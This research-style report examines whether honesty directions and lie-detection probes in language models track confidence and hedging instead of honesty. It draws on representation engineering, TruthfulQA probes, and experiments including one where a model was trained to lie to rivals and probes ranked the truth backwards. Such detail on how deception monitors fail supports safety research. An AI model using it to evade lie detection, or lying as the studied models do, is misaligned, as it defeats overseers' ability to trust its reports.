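# Confidence and hedging as confounds of honesty directions in language models

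## What an honesty direction is, and the four things it might track

An honesty direction is a direction in the space of a language model's internal states along which honest replies appear to differ from dishonest ones. Researchers use such directions to detect lies as a model writes and to push it toward honest answers. In *Representation Engineering*, an influential example, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) told chat models to be honest in some prompts and dishonest in others, then extracted the main axis of difference between the resulting internal states.

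Researchers who construct an honesty direction choose the label "honesty" themselves. If their honest examples also sounded more confident than the dishonest ones, or if the model had more information about them, the same procedure would produce a direction that mixes honesty with certainty, and no one could detect this from the calculation alone. Anyone who wants to use such a direction therefore has to find out what its scores track.

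### Reading and steering activations

At every layer, a language model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Most work on honesty takes the activation from the residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads and adds to. Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose the activation on a reply is (2, 1) and the honesty direction is (0.6, 0.8), a vector of length one. The reply's honesty score is the dot product of the two, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that compares a weighted sum like this one with a threshold.

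Zou and colleagues built a lie detector from such scores, summed over the 20 middle layers. When their model played a student who needed a good grade and claimed its D- was a B+, the dishonesty score went up. The score also went up in the honest version of the scene, on words where the model only mentioned the temptation to lie, so the detector was evidently responding to something besides lies.

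Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes. With a steering strength of 3, the activation (2, 1) becomes (3.8, 3.4), and its honesty score rises from 2.0 to 5.0. Zou and colleagues added their honesty vector to a model they had prompted to lie, and it correctly named Mount Everest as the highest mountain. When they subtracted the vector, an otherwise honest model put the highest mountain in the United States.

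Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for perpendicular ones to −1 for opposites. If a direction for confidence were (1, 0), its cosine similarity with the honesty direction above would be 0.6. Moving the activation one unit along the confidence direction, from (2, 1) to (3, 1), would then raise the honesty score from 2.0 to 2.6 without making the reply more honest. Directions in real models need not overlap like this. *Not One Belief* (2026) summarises work by Miao and Ungar, who found that a linear probe for accuracy and the direction behind a model's stated confidence were nearly perpendicular.

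Detectors are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random lie above a random honest reply. Suppose two lies score 3 and 1, and two honest replies score 2 and 0. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5, and an AUROC below that means the detector tends to score honest replies above lies. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, report an AUROC of 0.12 for one honesty probe on one set of lies. They also score 1,000 random directions on the same examples. The middle 95% of those AUROCs form the random band, and a direction whose AUROC falls inside it has done no better than a random direction.

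### Honesty, truthfulness and belief

Zou and colleagues take their definitions from *Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and his co-authors, which calls a model truthful if it avoids asserting false statements and honest if it asserts what it thinks is true. In a call for research on the subject, Evans gives the example of a system that believes the Earth is flat. The system is honest but not truthful if it says so, and truthful but not honest if it says the Earth is round to do better on science quizzes.

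A false answer may come from a capability failure, where the model states a mistaken belief, or from dishonesty, where it states something it does not believe. Checking only whether an answer is true does not distinguish the two. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy and honesty separately on 27 models from five families. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest under pressure (−0.60).

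"Belief" is an awkward term here. As a working definition, a model believes whatever it consistently asserts when it has no reason to say otherwise. This is close to the definition used by both Ren and colleagues and Al Zami and colleagues. Ren and colleagues ask the model a neutral question three times, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no matters. They record "no belief" if the answers disagree, and then do not count whatever the model says under pressure as a lie.

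This makes belief measurable, but it also ties honesty to confidence from the start. A model that would give the right answer four times in five gives it three times running only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), so under a rule that requires three matching answers, it would often be classed as having no belief to contradict. A looser rule risks the opposite mistake of attributing a belief to a model that doesn't have one. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, recorded a model's answer to a neutral question, asked again under pressure, and treated contradictions as candidate lies. About a quarter of the labels changed when another model reviewed them. They suspect that some of the apparent lies came from models with low confidence whose answers changed with the framing.

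### Internal confidence and expressed certainty

Internal confidence is the model's internal estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measure it by sampling 20 more answers to the same question and counting those that contradict the original. If 5 of the 20 do, confidence is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. Other researchers calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to the answer tokens, or train a probe to estimate it. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that token probabilities matched the models' real success rates best, repeated sampling came second, and the confidence the models stated when asked came last.

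A model can be highly confident in a wrong answer, such as a popular misconception. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained to predict semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning, failed to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, while probes trained directly on correctness succeeded. The literature does not always distinguish confidence from correctness. For example, *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) discusses much the same linear probes both as uncertainty estimators and as evidence for a "geometry of truth".

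Expressed certainty is how sure a speaker sounds. Yona and colleagues define it as the probability a reader would give the claim, judging by the reply alone. An answer with no hedging scores close to 1, so if the model's confidence is 0.75, the answer overstates it by about 0.25. The researchers tested GPT and Gemini models of the GPT-4 generation and found that expressed certainty was only loosely connected to the model's confidence. When asked for a plain answer, the models did not hedge at all, even when their confidence was low. When told to hedge if uncertain, they did, but their hedges often didn't match their confidence.

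In *Hedges*, Lakoff (1973) observed that belonging to a category is a matter of degree. "A robin is a bird" is plainly true, and "a penguin is a bird" is somewhat less so. Expressions like "kind of" adjust that degree, while others, like "I think", lower the speaker's commitment to a claim without changing its content. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) call both kinds weakeners and contrast them with strengtheners, such as "undoubtedly" or verbs like "realize" that take the truth of what follows for granted. Commitment is what matters for honesty, so this report uses "hedge" to mean a word or phrase that weakens commitment to a claim. A hedge conveys a range of confidence rather than an exact value. When Terranova and colleagues asked English speakers for the lowest and highest confidence that an expression could convey, the two bounds were 23 percentage points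 apart on average.

Some philosophers compare how confidently a speaker asserts a claim with how strongly the speaker believes it. In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili imagines a politician who thinks it 75% likely that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. "Certainly it has" overstates his belief by 0.25 and "perhaps it has" understates it by the same amount, but Marsili finds the overstatement more insincere. *Gradual Lies* (2026) defines the degree of a lie as the gap between the degree of assertion and the degree of belief. On views like these, honesty includes hedging in line with one's belief. The table below leaves that question open, and its belief column covers only the claim, without any hedge.

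### One question, seven replies

The correct answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is Canberra, and Sydney is a common mistake. The second column gives invented results for asking the question neutrally 20 times.

| Case | Neutral answers | Reply | True? | Matches belief? | Internal confidence | Expressed certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat truth | Canberra, 20 of 20 | "It's Canberra." | Yes | Yes | High | High |
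| Hedged truth | Canberra, 16 of 20 | "I think it's Canberra, but I'm not sure." | Yes | Yes | Middling | Low |
| Flat lie | Canberra, 20 of 20 | "It's Sydney." | No | No | High | High |
| Hedged lie | Canberra, 20 of 20 | "I think it's Sydney, but I'm not sure." | No | No | High | Low |
| Sincere error | Sydney, 20 of 20 | "It's Sydney." | No | Yes | High | High |
| Sincere "I don't know" | Scattered over many cities | "I don't know." | Yes, about the model | Yes | Low | Low |
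| False "I don't know" | Canberra, 20 of 20 | "I don't know." | No, about the model | No | High | Low |

Internal confidence in the table means how settled the model's own answer is, regardless of what it says. When the model lies, this is very different from its confidence in its statement. The model that says "Sydney" but would otherwise answer "Canberra" every time is fully confident in its own answer and not at all confident in its statement. A direction that tracked internal confidence would therefore be a poor lie detector, while one that tracked the probability the model assigns to its statement being true would be a decent one, except that it could mistake honest guesses for lies.

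The flat lie and the sincere error make the cleanest pair. Both use the same false sentence, with the same confidence and tone, and they differ only in whether the model believes it. The pair is hard to collect because someone has to establish what the model believes in each case. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) argue in *Did you lie?* that any test of a lie detector needs models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, and they built 13 models with verified hidden beliefs for this purpose.

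The two replies of "I don't know" share every word, but they differ in internal confidence as well as honesty, because the liar knows the answer and the honest speaker does not. Since the liar is the more confident of the two, a direction that tracked confidence as a sign of honesty would score the lie as more honest than the honest reply.

### Three claims to keep apart

The suspicion that an honesty direction "really measures confidence" can mean any of the following:

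1. Its scores follow wording: they depend on how certain the reply sounds, or on stock phrases such as "I don't know".
2. Its scores follow internal confidence: they depend on how settled the model's own answer is.
3. Steering with it changes the wording of replies without changing whether they match the model's belief.

One way to test the wording claim is to change the words while holding belief fixed. If the score differs as much between a flat lie and a hedged lie as between a lie and the truth, it depends heavily on wording. A second test holds the words fixed. Al Zami and colleagues select the replies in one dataset that consist of exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, these comprise 78 lies and 112 honest denials. A direction that ranks lies well on the full dataset but falls inside the random band on these replies was probably relying on the words. If it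 still separates the lies from the honest denials, wording cannot fully explain its performance, but internal confidence could.

To test whether an honesty direction tracks internal confidence, one would take sincere replies with matched wording and check whether their scores rise as the model's repeated answers agree more. One would then compare lies with honest replies at equal confidence. If the difference in score disappears, confidence explains it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) offers a useful template, although it studies truth rather than honesty. It takes the half of the questions on which a model is most confident and tests whether a probe ranks true and false statements better than the model's own confidence does. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, the models got 39% of these confident items wrong, and the probes' AUROC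 was higher by a median of 0.18 or 0.30, depending on how the probe was fitted. On datasets where 74% to 83% of the confident answers were right, a probe could add little. A version for honesty would likewise need plenty of confident lies and honest but uncertain replies.

The steering claim needs different evidence, because a direction that detects a property well may have little effect when added to the activations. Zou and colleagues found this with a direction for utility, which is roughly how pleasant a situation is. The version from logistic regression classified best but barely changed what the model wrote. Evidence for the steering claim would come from counting the replies in each row of the table before and after steering. If flat lies turn into hedged lies and false denials of knowledge, and the model states the answer it believes no more often than before, then steering has changed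 only the wording.

Summary scores can hide such a shift. Ren and colleagues define honesty as one minus the share of lies, and they count non-committal replies as evasion rather than lying. A model that steering has made vaguer would therefore score as more honest even if it told no more truths, and a false "I don't know" would not count as a lie. Steering along a confidence direction may be enough to produce this effect. In an experiment by Kumaran that *Not One Belief* describes, steering Gemma models along a direction for verbal confidence changed how often they declined to answer.

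## How certainty gets into the data from which the direction is built

An honesty direction is built from two sets of examples, one labelled honest or true and the other dishonest or false. These sets can also differ in certainty, for reasons that depend on how the examples are produced. The honest examples are probably more certain in some datasets and more hedged in others.

### Honest and dishonest instructions over the same statements

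Zou and colleagues begin with true statements. They present each statement to a chat model twice as if it were the model's own reply, once after the instruction "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same instruction with "a dishonest person" replacing "an honest person". They cut the statement off after each token and record the activation at that point, so a ten-token statement gives ten pairs of activations.

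They then subtract one activation in each pair from the other, flip the sign of every second difference, and run principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axis along which a set of vectors varies most. PCA starts by subtracting the average, so without the flips it would remove the average difference between honest and dishonest activations, which is what the researchers want to find. With the flips, the main axis lies close to the difference of means if that difference is consistent across pairs and larger than the other variation.

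This recipe prevents either side from containing more hedges by using the same words on both. But this also means that the "dishonest" examples contain no false statements. Each is a true sentence that follows an instruction to be dishonest, and it differs from its honest counterpart only in the instruction and its effect on the model's later processing. Zou and colleagues report that their direction classifies over 90% of held-out examples correctly, but the task was to tell which of the two instructions the model had received.

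Certainty could still enter through the model's next-word predictions. After "The capital of Australia is", a model pretending to be honest has one obvious continuation, while a model pretending to be dishonest can choose among many wrong cities. The dishonest model's predictions are probably more spread out, and it probably gives the true next word, "Canberra", a lower probability. If so, the model is more certain on the honest side, and the direction includes certainty with a positive sign.

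This is a conjecture, but two observations by Zou and colleagues fit it. Their lie detector also responded to hallucinations, which are not lies and presumably come with low confidence. In the scene where a student honestly admits to a D-, the model gave the letter D a probability of only 39.8%, with 37.3% for C and most of the rest split between A and B. Zou and colleagues read this as a sign of potential dishonesty, but a flat distribution over the next token is also a standard sign of uncertainty, so the example fits either reading.

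*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives a more direct reason to be careful with instruction pairs. Jayabahu gave models a secret bit (0 or 1) to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In one control, Jayabahu inserted replies that stated no value for the bit, so none could be a lie about it. Probes still separated the honest instructions from the deceptive ones.

Later deception probes are trained on the same kind of contrast, and Jayabahu cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for them on held-out cases of strategic deception. Scores this high suggest the instruction contrast has something in common with realistic deception, but we can't tell from them whether that is a mismatch with belief, a deceptive role, or something else that usually goes with both.

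Zou and colleagues use a different template for their truthfulness directions. For several question-answering datasets, they show the model a question with an answer and end the prompt with "The probability of the answer being correct is". They take the activation from the last token, where the model is about to estimate that probability. Because the prompt directly requests a confidence estimate, the resulting direction may be a good guide to which answers the model assigns a high probability, but it would be a mistake to call it a measure of honesty.

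The small size of these datasets adds another risk. Zou and colleagues found that 5 to 128 stimuli usually suffice, but they acknowledge that a random sample sometimes contains superficial features that PCA then picks up. With five examples on each side, certainty could correlate with the label by chance.

### True and false answers from TruthfulQA

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) instead built the directions in *Inference-Time Intervention* from labelled answers in *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark with a strict standard of truth. The benchmark has 817 questions, with an average of 3.2 true and 4.1 false reference answers each. Li and colleagues turned these into 5,918 question-answer pairs.

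They ran each pair through LLaMA-7B and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. An attention head is a component that gathers information from earlier tokens and adds the result to the residual stream. For each head, they trained a linear probe on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest. Many heads did no better than chance, but the best classified 83.3% of the held-out pairs correctly.

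This gives two candidate directions per head. One is the probe's weight vector, which is perpendicular to the probe's boundary between true and false answers. The other, which Li and colleagues call the mass mean shift, is the average activation on true answers minus the average on false ones. They preferred the mass mean shift for steering because it worked better.

People wrote the false answers in this recipe, and the model may well represent some of them as true, so the answers are not lies. The direction therefore captures whatever the true reference answers have in common, which can include their style.

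Some of these true answers are very cautious. The recommended answer to certain questions is "I have no comment", and for others it rejects the premise. Asked for the world's favourite airline, a truthful respondent is supposed to say that people would disagree, whereas LLaMA-7B answered "Singapore Airlines". Non-committal replies count as truthful on this benchmark, so its main metric multiplies truthfulness by informativeness to prevent a model from getting a top score by replying "I have no comment" to everything.

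Across the newer version of the benchmark, true answers contain more hedge words than false ones, though hedging is rare in both. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that hedge words make up about 0.5% of the words in true answers and 0.2% in false ones. This version pairs one true answer with one false answer for each of 790 questions. The answers average about nine words, so there is roughly one hedge word in every 20 true answers and one in every 60 false answers.

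The word list only roughly matches hedging in the sense of weakened commitment. It includes "probably" and "might", but also "often" and "usually", which can simply state frequency. It leaves out "I have no comment" and phrases like "people would disagree", so it misses the most cautious answers.

True and false answers differ far more in negation than in hedging. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation such as "No" or "There is no", compared with 6% of the false ones, and the word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Namjoo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, without showing it the questions. It was right 68.9% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.715. Removing the hedging feature lowered the AUROC only to 0.707, while removing the two negation features lowered it to 0.592.

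A flat "No" sounds certain, so negation, the strongest cue in TruthfulQA, may make the true answers sound more certain. But the classifier also counts "I have no comment" as a negation because it contains the word "no", so some of the negation signal could come from replies that avoid the question.

LLaMA-7B's internal confidence seems to differ little between true and false answers. When Li and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the options in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a true answer had the highest probability 25.7% of the time. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, Lin, Chua and Evans (2025) explain that each correct answer competes with four or five incorrect ones, so random choice would succeed 17% to 20% of the time.

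On ordinary factual questions, a model's confident answers are more often right. If researchers built a direction from true and false answers to these questions, it would probably carry internal confidence with a positive sign, because the model would be surer of the true answers. The same method can therefore produce different mixtures depending on the questions.

### Role-played personas

A third approach is to have the model play honest and dishonest characters and collect the replies it writes. Unlike the fixed statements of the first approach, these replies include real lies, but the researcher no longer controls their wording. If the honest character is a conscientious doctor and the dishonest one is a salesman, the doctor will say "it's probably a virus, but I'd want to run a test" and the salesman will say "this cures everything", so the honest replies are more hedged. If the dishonest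 character is instead a suspect who claims not to remember anything, the dishonest replies are more hedged.

Zou and colleagues demonstrate their detector on two scenes that differ in more than honesty. In the honest one, a student confesses to copying a friend's homework and takes full responsibility. In the dishonest one, a killer tells the police it was self-defence. Both replies are assertive, so certainty does not confound this comparison, but the scenes also differ in remorse and in the seriousness of the offence.

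Researchers often label a reply honest or deceptive according to the instruction that produced it, but models do not always follow their instructions. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often such labels match the model's behaviour. If the model lies at a rate of *d*<sub>h</sub> under honest instructions and *d*<sub>d</sub> under deceptive ones, and both kinds of instruction are equally common, the share of correct labels is ½[(1 − *d*<sub>h</sub>) + *d*<sub>d</sub>]. With lying rates of 5% and 80%, that is 87.5%. The fixed true statements of Zou and colleagues contain no lies under either instruction, so both rates are zero and the share is 50%.

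When a model doesn't behave as instructed, a probe may track the instruction rather than the behaviour. Jayabahu tested instruction-trained probes on replies that models gave to rivals under deceptive instructions. Only some of these replies were lies, and only two of the five tests had enough replies of both kinds to be informative. The AUROC was 0.607 in one, slightly better than chance, and 0.080 in the other, where the probe ranked the replies almost exactly backwards.

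The wording of the personas may also matter a great deal. Jayabahu, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) trained about 2,000 deception probes with different pairs of contrasting system prompts and scored them on the same data. The choice of prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC.

### What an imbalance does to a difference of means

A toy model with two variables shows how large the effect can be. Let *b* be +1 if a reply matches the language model's belief and −1 if it does not. Let *c* be +*s* if the reply is assertive and −*s* if it is hedged, where *s* is how strongly certainty affects the activations relative to honesty. Suppose the two variables lie along perpendicular directions, so that each activation is the pair (*b*, *c*).

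If 20% of the honest replies and 90% of the dishonest ones in a persona dataset are assertive, the average honest reply has *b* = 1 and *c* = 0.2*s* − 0.8*s* = −0.6*s*, and the average dishonest reply has *b* = −1 and *c* = 0.9*s* − 0.1*s* = 0.8*s*. Subtracting the dishonest average from the honest one gives the direction (2, −1.4*s*).

The score of a reply is its dot product with this direction:

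| Reply | Activation | Score | *s* = 1 | *s* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged truth | (1, −*s*) | 2 + 1.4*s*² | 3.4 | 5.15 |
| Flat truth | (1, *s*) | 2 − 1.4*s*² | 0.6 | −1.15 |
| Hedged lie | (−1, −*s*) | −2 + 1.4*s*² | −0.6 | 1.15 |
| Flat lie | (−1, *s*) | −2 − 1.4*s*² | −3.4 | −5.15 |

Replacing a lie with the truth always adds 4 to the score, while replacing an assertive reply with a hedged one adds 2.8*s*². When *s* is greater than about 1.2, the second effect is larger, so a hedged lie scores as more honest than an assertive truth. The effect of hedging grows with *s*² because a larger *s* increases both the weight of certainty in the direction and how much certainty varies in the replies being scored.

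In general, if the share of assertive replies differs between the two sets by *g*, the order reverses when *s* exceeds 1/√*g*. Which replies are misranked depends on which set is more assertive. If it is the honest set, the direction will then rank assertive lies above hedged truths.

If each hedge word counted in TruthfulQA belongs to a different answer, the shares of hedged answers differ by about 0.03. By this formula, certainty would then have to affect the activations nearly six times as strongly as truth to reverse the order. For opening negations the difference is 0.19, so negation would have to affect the activations only about 2.3 times as strongly as truth. Judging by word counts alone, a direction from TruthfulQA is at greater risk from negation than from hedging. The calculation ignores replies such as "I have no comment", which could increase the difference for hedging.

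The difference of means is especially prone to this problem because it includes every average difference between the two sets, whether or not it helps to classify them. Logistic regression could learn to ignore certainty in the example above, since belief separates the two sets perfectly. Its advantage is smaller in real activations, where belief is harder to decode and a probe can gain accuracy from any feature that correlates with the label.

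### Why high held-out accuracy does not reveal the problem

Researchers usually check a direction on examples they did not use to build it. This guards against overfitting, but held-out examples from the same source have the same imbalance. The next table takes the direction from the persona example with *s* = 1.5 and applies it to test sets with different shares of assertive replies. A reply is classified as honest if its score is above zero, and a high AUROC means that honest replies tend to outscore lies.

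| Assertive among honest replies | Assertive among lies | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in training | 90%, as in training | 85% | 0.98 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 20% | 15% | 0.28 |

The direction misclassifies every truth stated without hedging and every hedged lie, but these make up too little of the training mix to lower its AUROC much below 0.98, normally an excellent result. On the same mix, a detector that responded only to hedging, with no information about belief, would also reach 85% accuracy.

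Something like the last row has happened with TruthfulQA. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new questions on popular misconceptions, each with a true and a false answer, and told it to reverse the usual style of the answers. The true answers were short, bare assertions, while the false ones were longer, opened with a negation and contained one hedge. They then trained linear classifiers on the internal representations of nine models, using the original TruthfulQA answers, and tested whether the classifiers could pick the true answer in each new pair. For five of the nine models, the classifiers did worse than chance. The classifier for Llama-3.2-3B was right only 26.7% of the time, although it scored 63.4% on questions with naturally written answers.

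After the researchers removed the TruthfulQA pairs whose style most clearly revealed the true answer and trained again, accuracy on the reversed questions rose to 45.0%, which suggests that style had caused much of the failure. The new answers changed negation, hedging and length together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of hedging. Some of the false answers are awkwardly worded, such as "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice", and this may also have lowered the classifiers' accuracy.

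The probe accuracy that Li and colleagues report on TruthfulQA could also come partly from recognising paraphrases of answers in the training set. Lin, Chua and Evans note that many of the benchmark's reference answers are paraphrases of each other. Li and colleagues describe a random split of the question-answer pairs, which would put some paraphrases in the training set and others in the held-out set.

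If certainty and honesty always go together in the training data, held-out data from the same source can't distinguish them. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with the secret-bit game. When the model talks to an ally, the true bit is also the answer that the task prescribes. Training a probe on these conversations to predict the truth therefore uses the same labels as training it to predict the prescribed answer, and produces the same probe.

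The two interpretations make different predictions when the model talks to a rival, because the prescribed answer is then the opposite of the truth. The probe's AUROC for the prescribed answer and its AUROC for the truth must then add up to one, so if the first is 0.9, the second is 0.1.

Jayabahu tested this on a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to lie to rivals every time. At the final layer, probes trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be decoded from them. These probes had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels.

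A second experiment shows more directly that held-out accuracy can fail to show which probe to trust. Jayabahu took two probes for Llama-3.1-8B, one trained under the system prompt used in the test and the other under a different prompt. Both classified held-out conversations with allies perfectly, but on the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The reversal doesn't always happen. Probes trained on allies kept AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit. In several of the models where the probe failed at the final layer, it worked perfectly at earlier layers. Under aliasing, what a probe tracks can therefore depend on the model, the prompt and the layer.

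Jayabahu's experiments are about prescribed answers, not certainty, and they use a simple game with one-token replies in which the prompt usually states the truth. The argument about labels still applies to certainty. If every honest example is hedged and every dishonest one is assertive, a probe for honesty is also a probe for hedging. On assertive truths and hedged lies, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for honesty and for hedging must add up to one.

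Most real datasets are less extreme and include some examples that don't fit the correlation between certainty and honesty. Anyone with the data can score those examples separately, but there may be few of them. With the proportions in the persona example, a test set of 100 honest replies and 100 lies would contain 20 unhedged honest replies and only 10 hedged lies.

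## Testing whether honesty scores follow the model's own uncertainty

A model that invents someone's date of birth usually has no firm answer and is making a plausible guess rather than hiding the real date. If the lie detector of Zou and colleagues responded to hallucinations because the model was uncertain, it would also flag honest guesses. The researchers give no counts for the hallucinations and don't report how confident the model was in them, so we can't tell whether uncertainty caused the detector's response.

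### A hesitant D

In the exam-grade example described earlier, the model honestly admitted to a D-, giving the letter D a probability of 39.8% and C 37.3%. Zou and colleagues saw potential for dishonesty in this, but the model may just have been unsure.

The distribution's entropy, a measure of its spread, is 1.78 bits, close to the 2 bits of an even split among four letters. The probabilities of A, B, C and D add up to exactly 100%, which leaves nothing for F, so the researchers may have rescaled them to cover only these four letters.

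The model could be uncertain about the grade, even though the prompt states it, which would be ordinary uncertainty about a fact. Or it could represent the grade correctly but be uncertain whether its character would admit to it, which is close to what Zou and colleagues have in mind.

The probabilities are only weak evidence of whether the model is lying or unsure of the grade. A student who lies to get a high grade would presumably claim an A or a B, and in the version of the scene where the model does lie, it claims a B+. Here A and B together get 22.9%, much less than C. A model that was partly unsure of the grade might well favour a neighbouring letter, but so might one that was lying cautiously.

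Simple changes to the prompt would help show whether the model was responding to a motive to lie or was unsure of the grade. One is to ask neutrally what the student's original grade was. If the model then gives D a probability near 100%, it can still identify the grade. Another is to keep the grade but remove the motive, for example by adding that the student already has a university place and no longer cares about marks. The probability of D should rise if the motive had lowered it, and stay about the same if the model was unsure of the grade. To test whether the detector responds to uncertainty or to dishonesty, one could compare its score on this letter with its scores where the distribution is equally flat but there is no motive to lie, such as at the first word of an obscure politician's birthplace.

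### When a probe and the model's answer disagree

Zou and colleagues make a similar inference on a larger scale. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model gave the highest probability to the right answer only 29.9% of the time. Choosing answers with a truthfulness direction read from the model's activations gave the right answer 65.9% to 69.8% of the time, depending on the examples used to build the direction. They attribute much of this gap to dishonesty, arguing that the model gives answers that conflict with its own concept of truth.

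However, they also asked the model to rate how truthful each answer was, using one of seven verbal ratings. This reached 59.2% without reading any activations, which closes most of the gap for this model and suggests that the standard score was a poor measure of what the model would say if asked. For the 7-billion-parameter version, asking hardly helped (32.2%, against 55.0% to 58.9% for the direction), so something else must explain the gap there.

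In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) studied two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. For each question, they compared the probability the model gave to an answer with the probability from a linear probe trained to recognise correct answers. They used the label "deception" only for cases where the probe was confidently right and the model's output was confidently wrong, and stressed that even this would not establish an intention to deceive.

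Such cases were rare on two of their three datasets, one of yes-or-no questions from web searches and one of science exam questions. In most disagreements, either the probe or the output had low confidence. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their probabilities more closely matched how often they were right. On the science questions, averaging the probe's and the output's probabilities raised GPT-J's accuracy to 90.5%, from 88.6% for the probe alone, so the output contained information that the probe lacked.

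Only the third dataset, CREAK, produced many confident contradictions. It consists of true and false assertions, and GPT-J's output was right on 50.4% of them, no better than chance, while the probe was right on 71.0%. A model that performs at chance on a true-or-false task may have failed to handle the format. Liu and colleagues think better prompts would probably have changed the results, especially on CREAK.

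### Splitting the answers by confidence

If low confidence can produce the same disagreements as dishonesty, the natural remedy is to exclude the uncertain answers. Suppose a model gives 200 answers. It is confident in 100, of which 80 are right, and unsure of the other 100, of which 20 are right. One probe flags an answer as wrong whenever the model is unsure. Another responds imperfectly to whether the answer is true, flagging 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, whatever the model's confidence.

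| Answers | Number | Flagged by the confidence probe | Flagged by the truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 80 | 0 | 16 |
| Confident and wrong | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Unsure and right | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Unsure and wrong | 80 | 80 | 64 |

Over all 200 answers, the confidence probe and the truth probe each catch 80 of the 100 errors, raise 20 false alarms and have an AUROC of 0.80. Among the confident answers, the confidence probe catches none of the 20 errors and its AUROC falls to 0.50, while the truth probe catches 16 and its AUROC stays at 0.80.

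Accuracy would not show this difference, even among the confident answers. The confidence probe passes all 100 of them and is right on 80. The truth probe is also right on 80, since it passes 64 true answers and flags 16 false ones. To see the difference, one has to look at the false answers separately or use a measure like AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common they are.

Real confidence is a matter of degree, so it still varies within the confident group. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, described earlier, allows for this by comparing the probe with the model's confidence on the more confident half of the claims. The researchers add "Is this claim true?" to each claim and read the probability of "Yes". The further this is from 50%, the more confident the model is. The probe's edge is its AUROC minus that of the probability of "Yes". A probe that only copied the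 model's confidence could still rank a 99% claim above a 90% one, but it would have no edge.

The study covers two kinds of probe and 15 models, which range from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. Its datasets include Geometry of Truth, a set of short statements like "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia"; RTE, on whether one text implies another; IMDB, on the sentiment of film reviews; and BoolQ, which has the same sort of yes-or-no questions that Liu and colleagues used, with a passage to consult.

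| Dataset | Confident answers that are wrong | Median edge, difference of means | Median edge, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 39% | +0.18 | +0.30 |
| RTE | 26% | +0.05 | +0.02 |
| IMDB | 18% | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| BoolQ | 17% | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| Geometry of Truth | 12% | +0.03 | +0.13 |

Both probes have a positive edge on TruthfulQA for every model. On Geometry of Truth, the logistic probe has a positive edge for all 15 models, though some are close to zero, and the difference-of-means probe has one for 11. A shortage of confident errors can't be the only cause of the small edges on the other datasets, because Geometry of Truth has the lowest share of confident errors but a larger logistic edge than RTE. RTE has only 277 examples, which may be too few to train a good probe.

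The medians also hide large differences between models. On TruthfulQA, the logistic edge falls from +0.25 for the Llama chat model with 8 billion parameters to +0.12 with 70 billion and +0.06 with 405 billion. In this family, a probe adds less to the answers the model gives when asked as the model gets larger. But Qwen3-27B has an edge of at least +0.25 on every dataset with results.

A positive edge shows that the probe uses something besides the model's stated confidence, but not that the model had this information and left it out of its answers. The probes learn from labelled examples, while the model answers without any, so part of the edge may come from that training. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on labelled examples, its answers became more accurate than the probe by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, but remained 1.7 points less accurate on the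 web-search questions.

### Misconceptions and ordinary questions

*The Confidence Manifold* finds a similar contrast between TruthfulQA and other datasets. On TruthfulQA, probes for four models had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.94, while three measures based on the models' outputs had AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.64. These measures were token entropy, semantic entropy and P(True), which is the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether an answer is correct.

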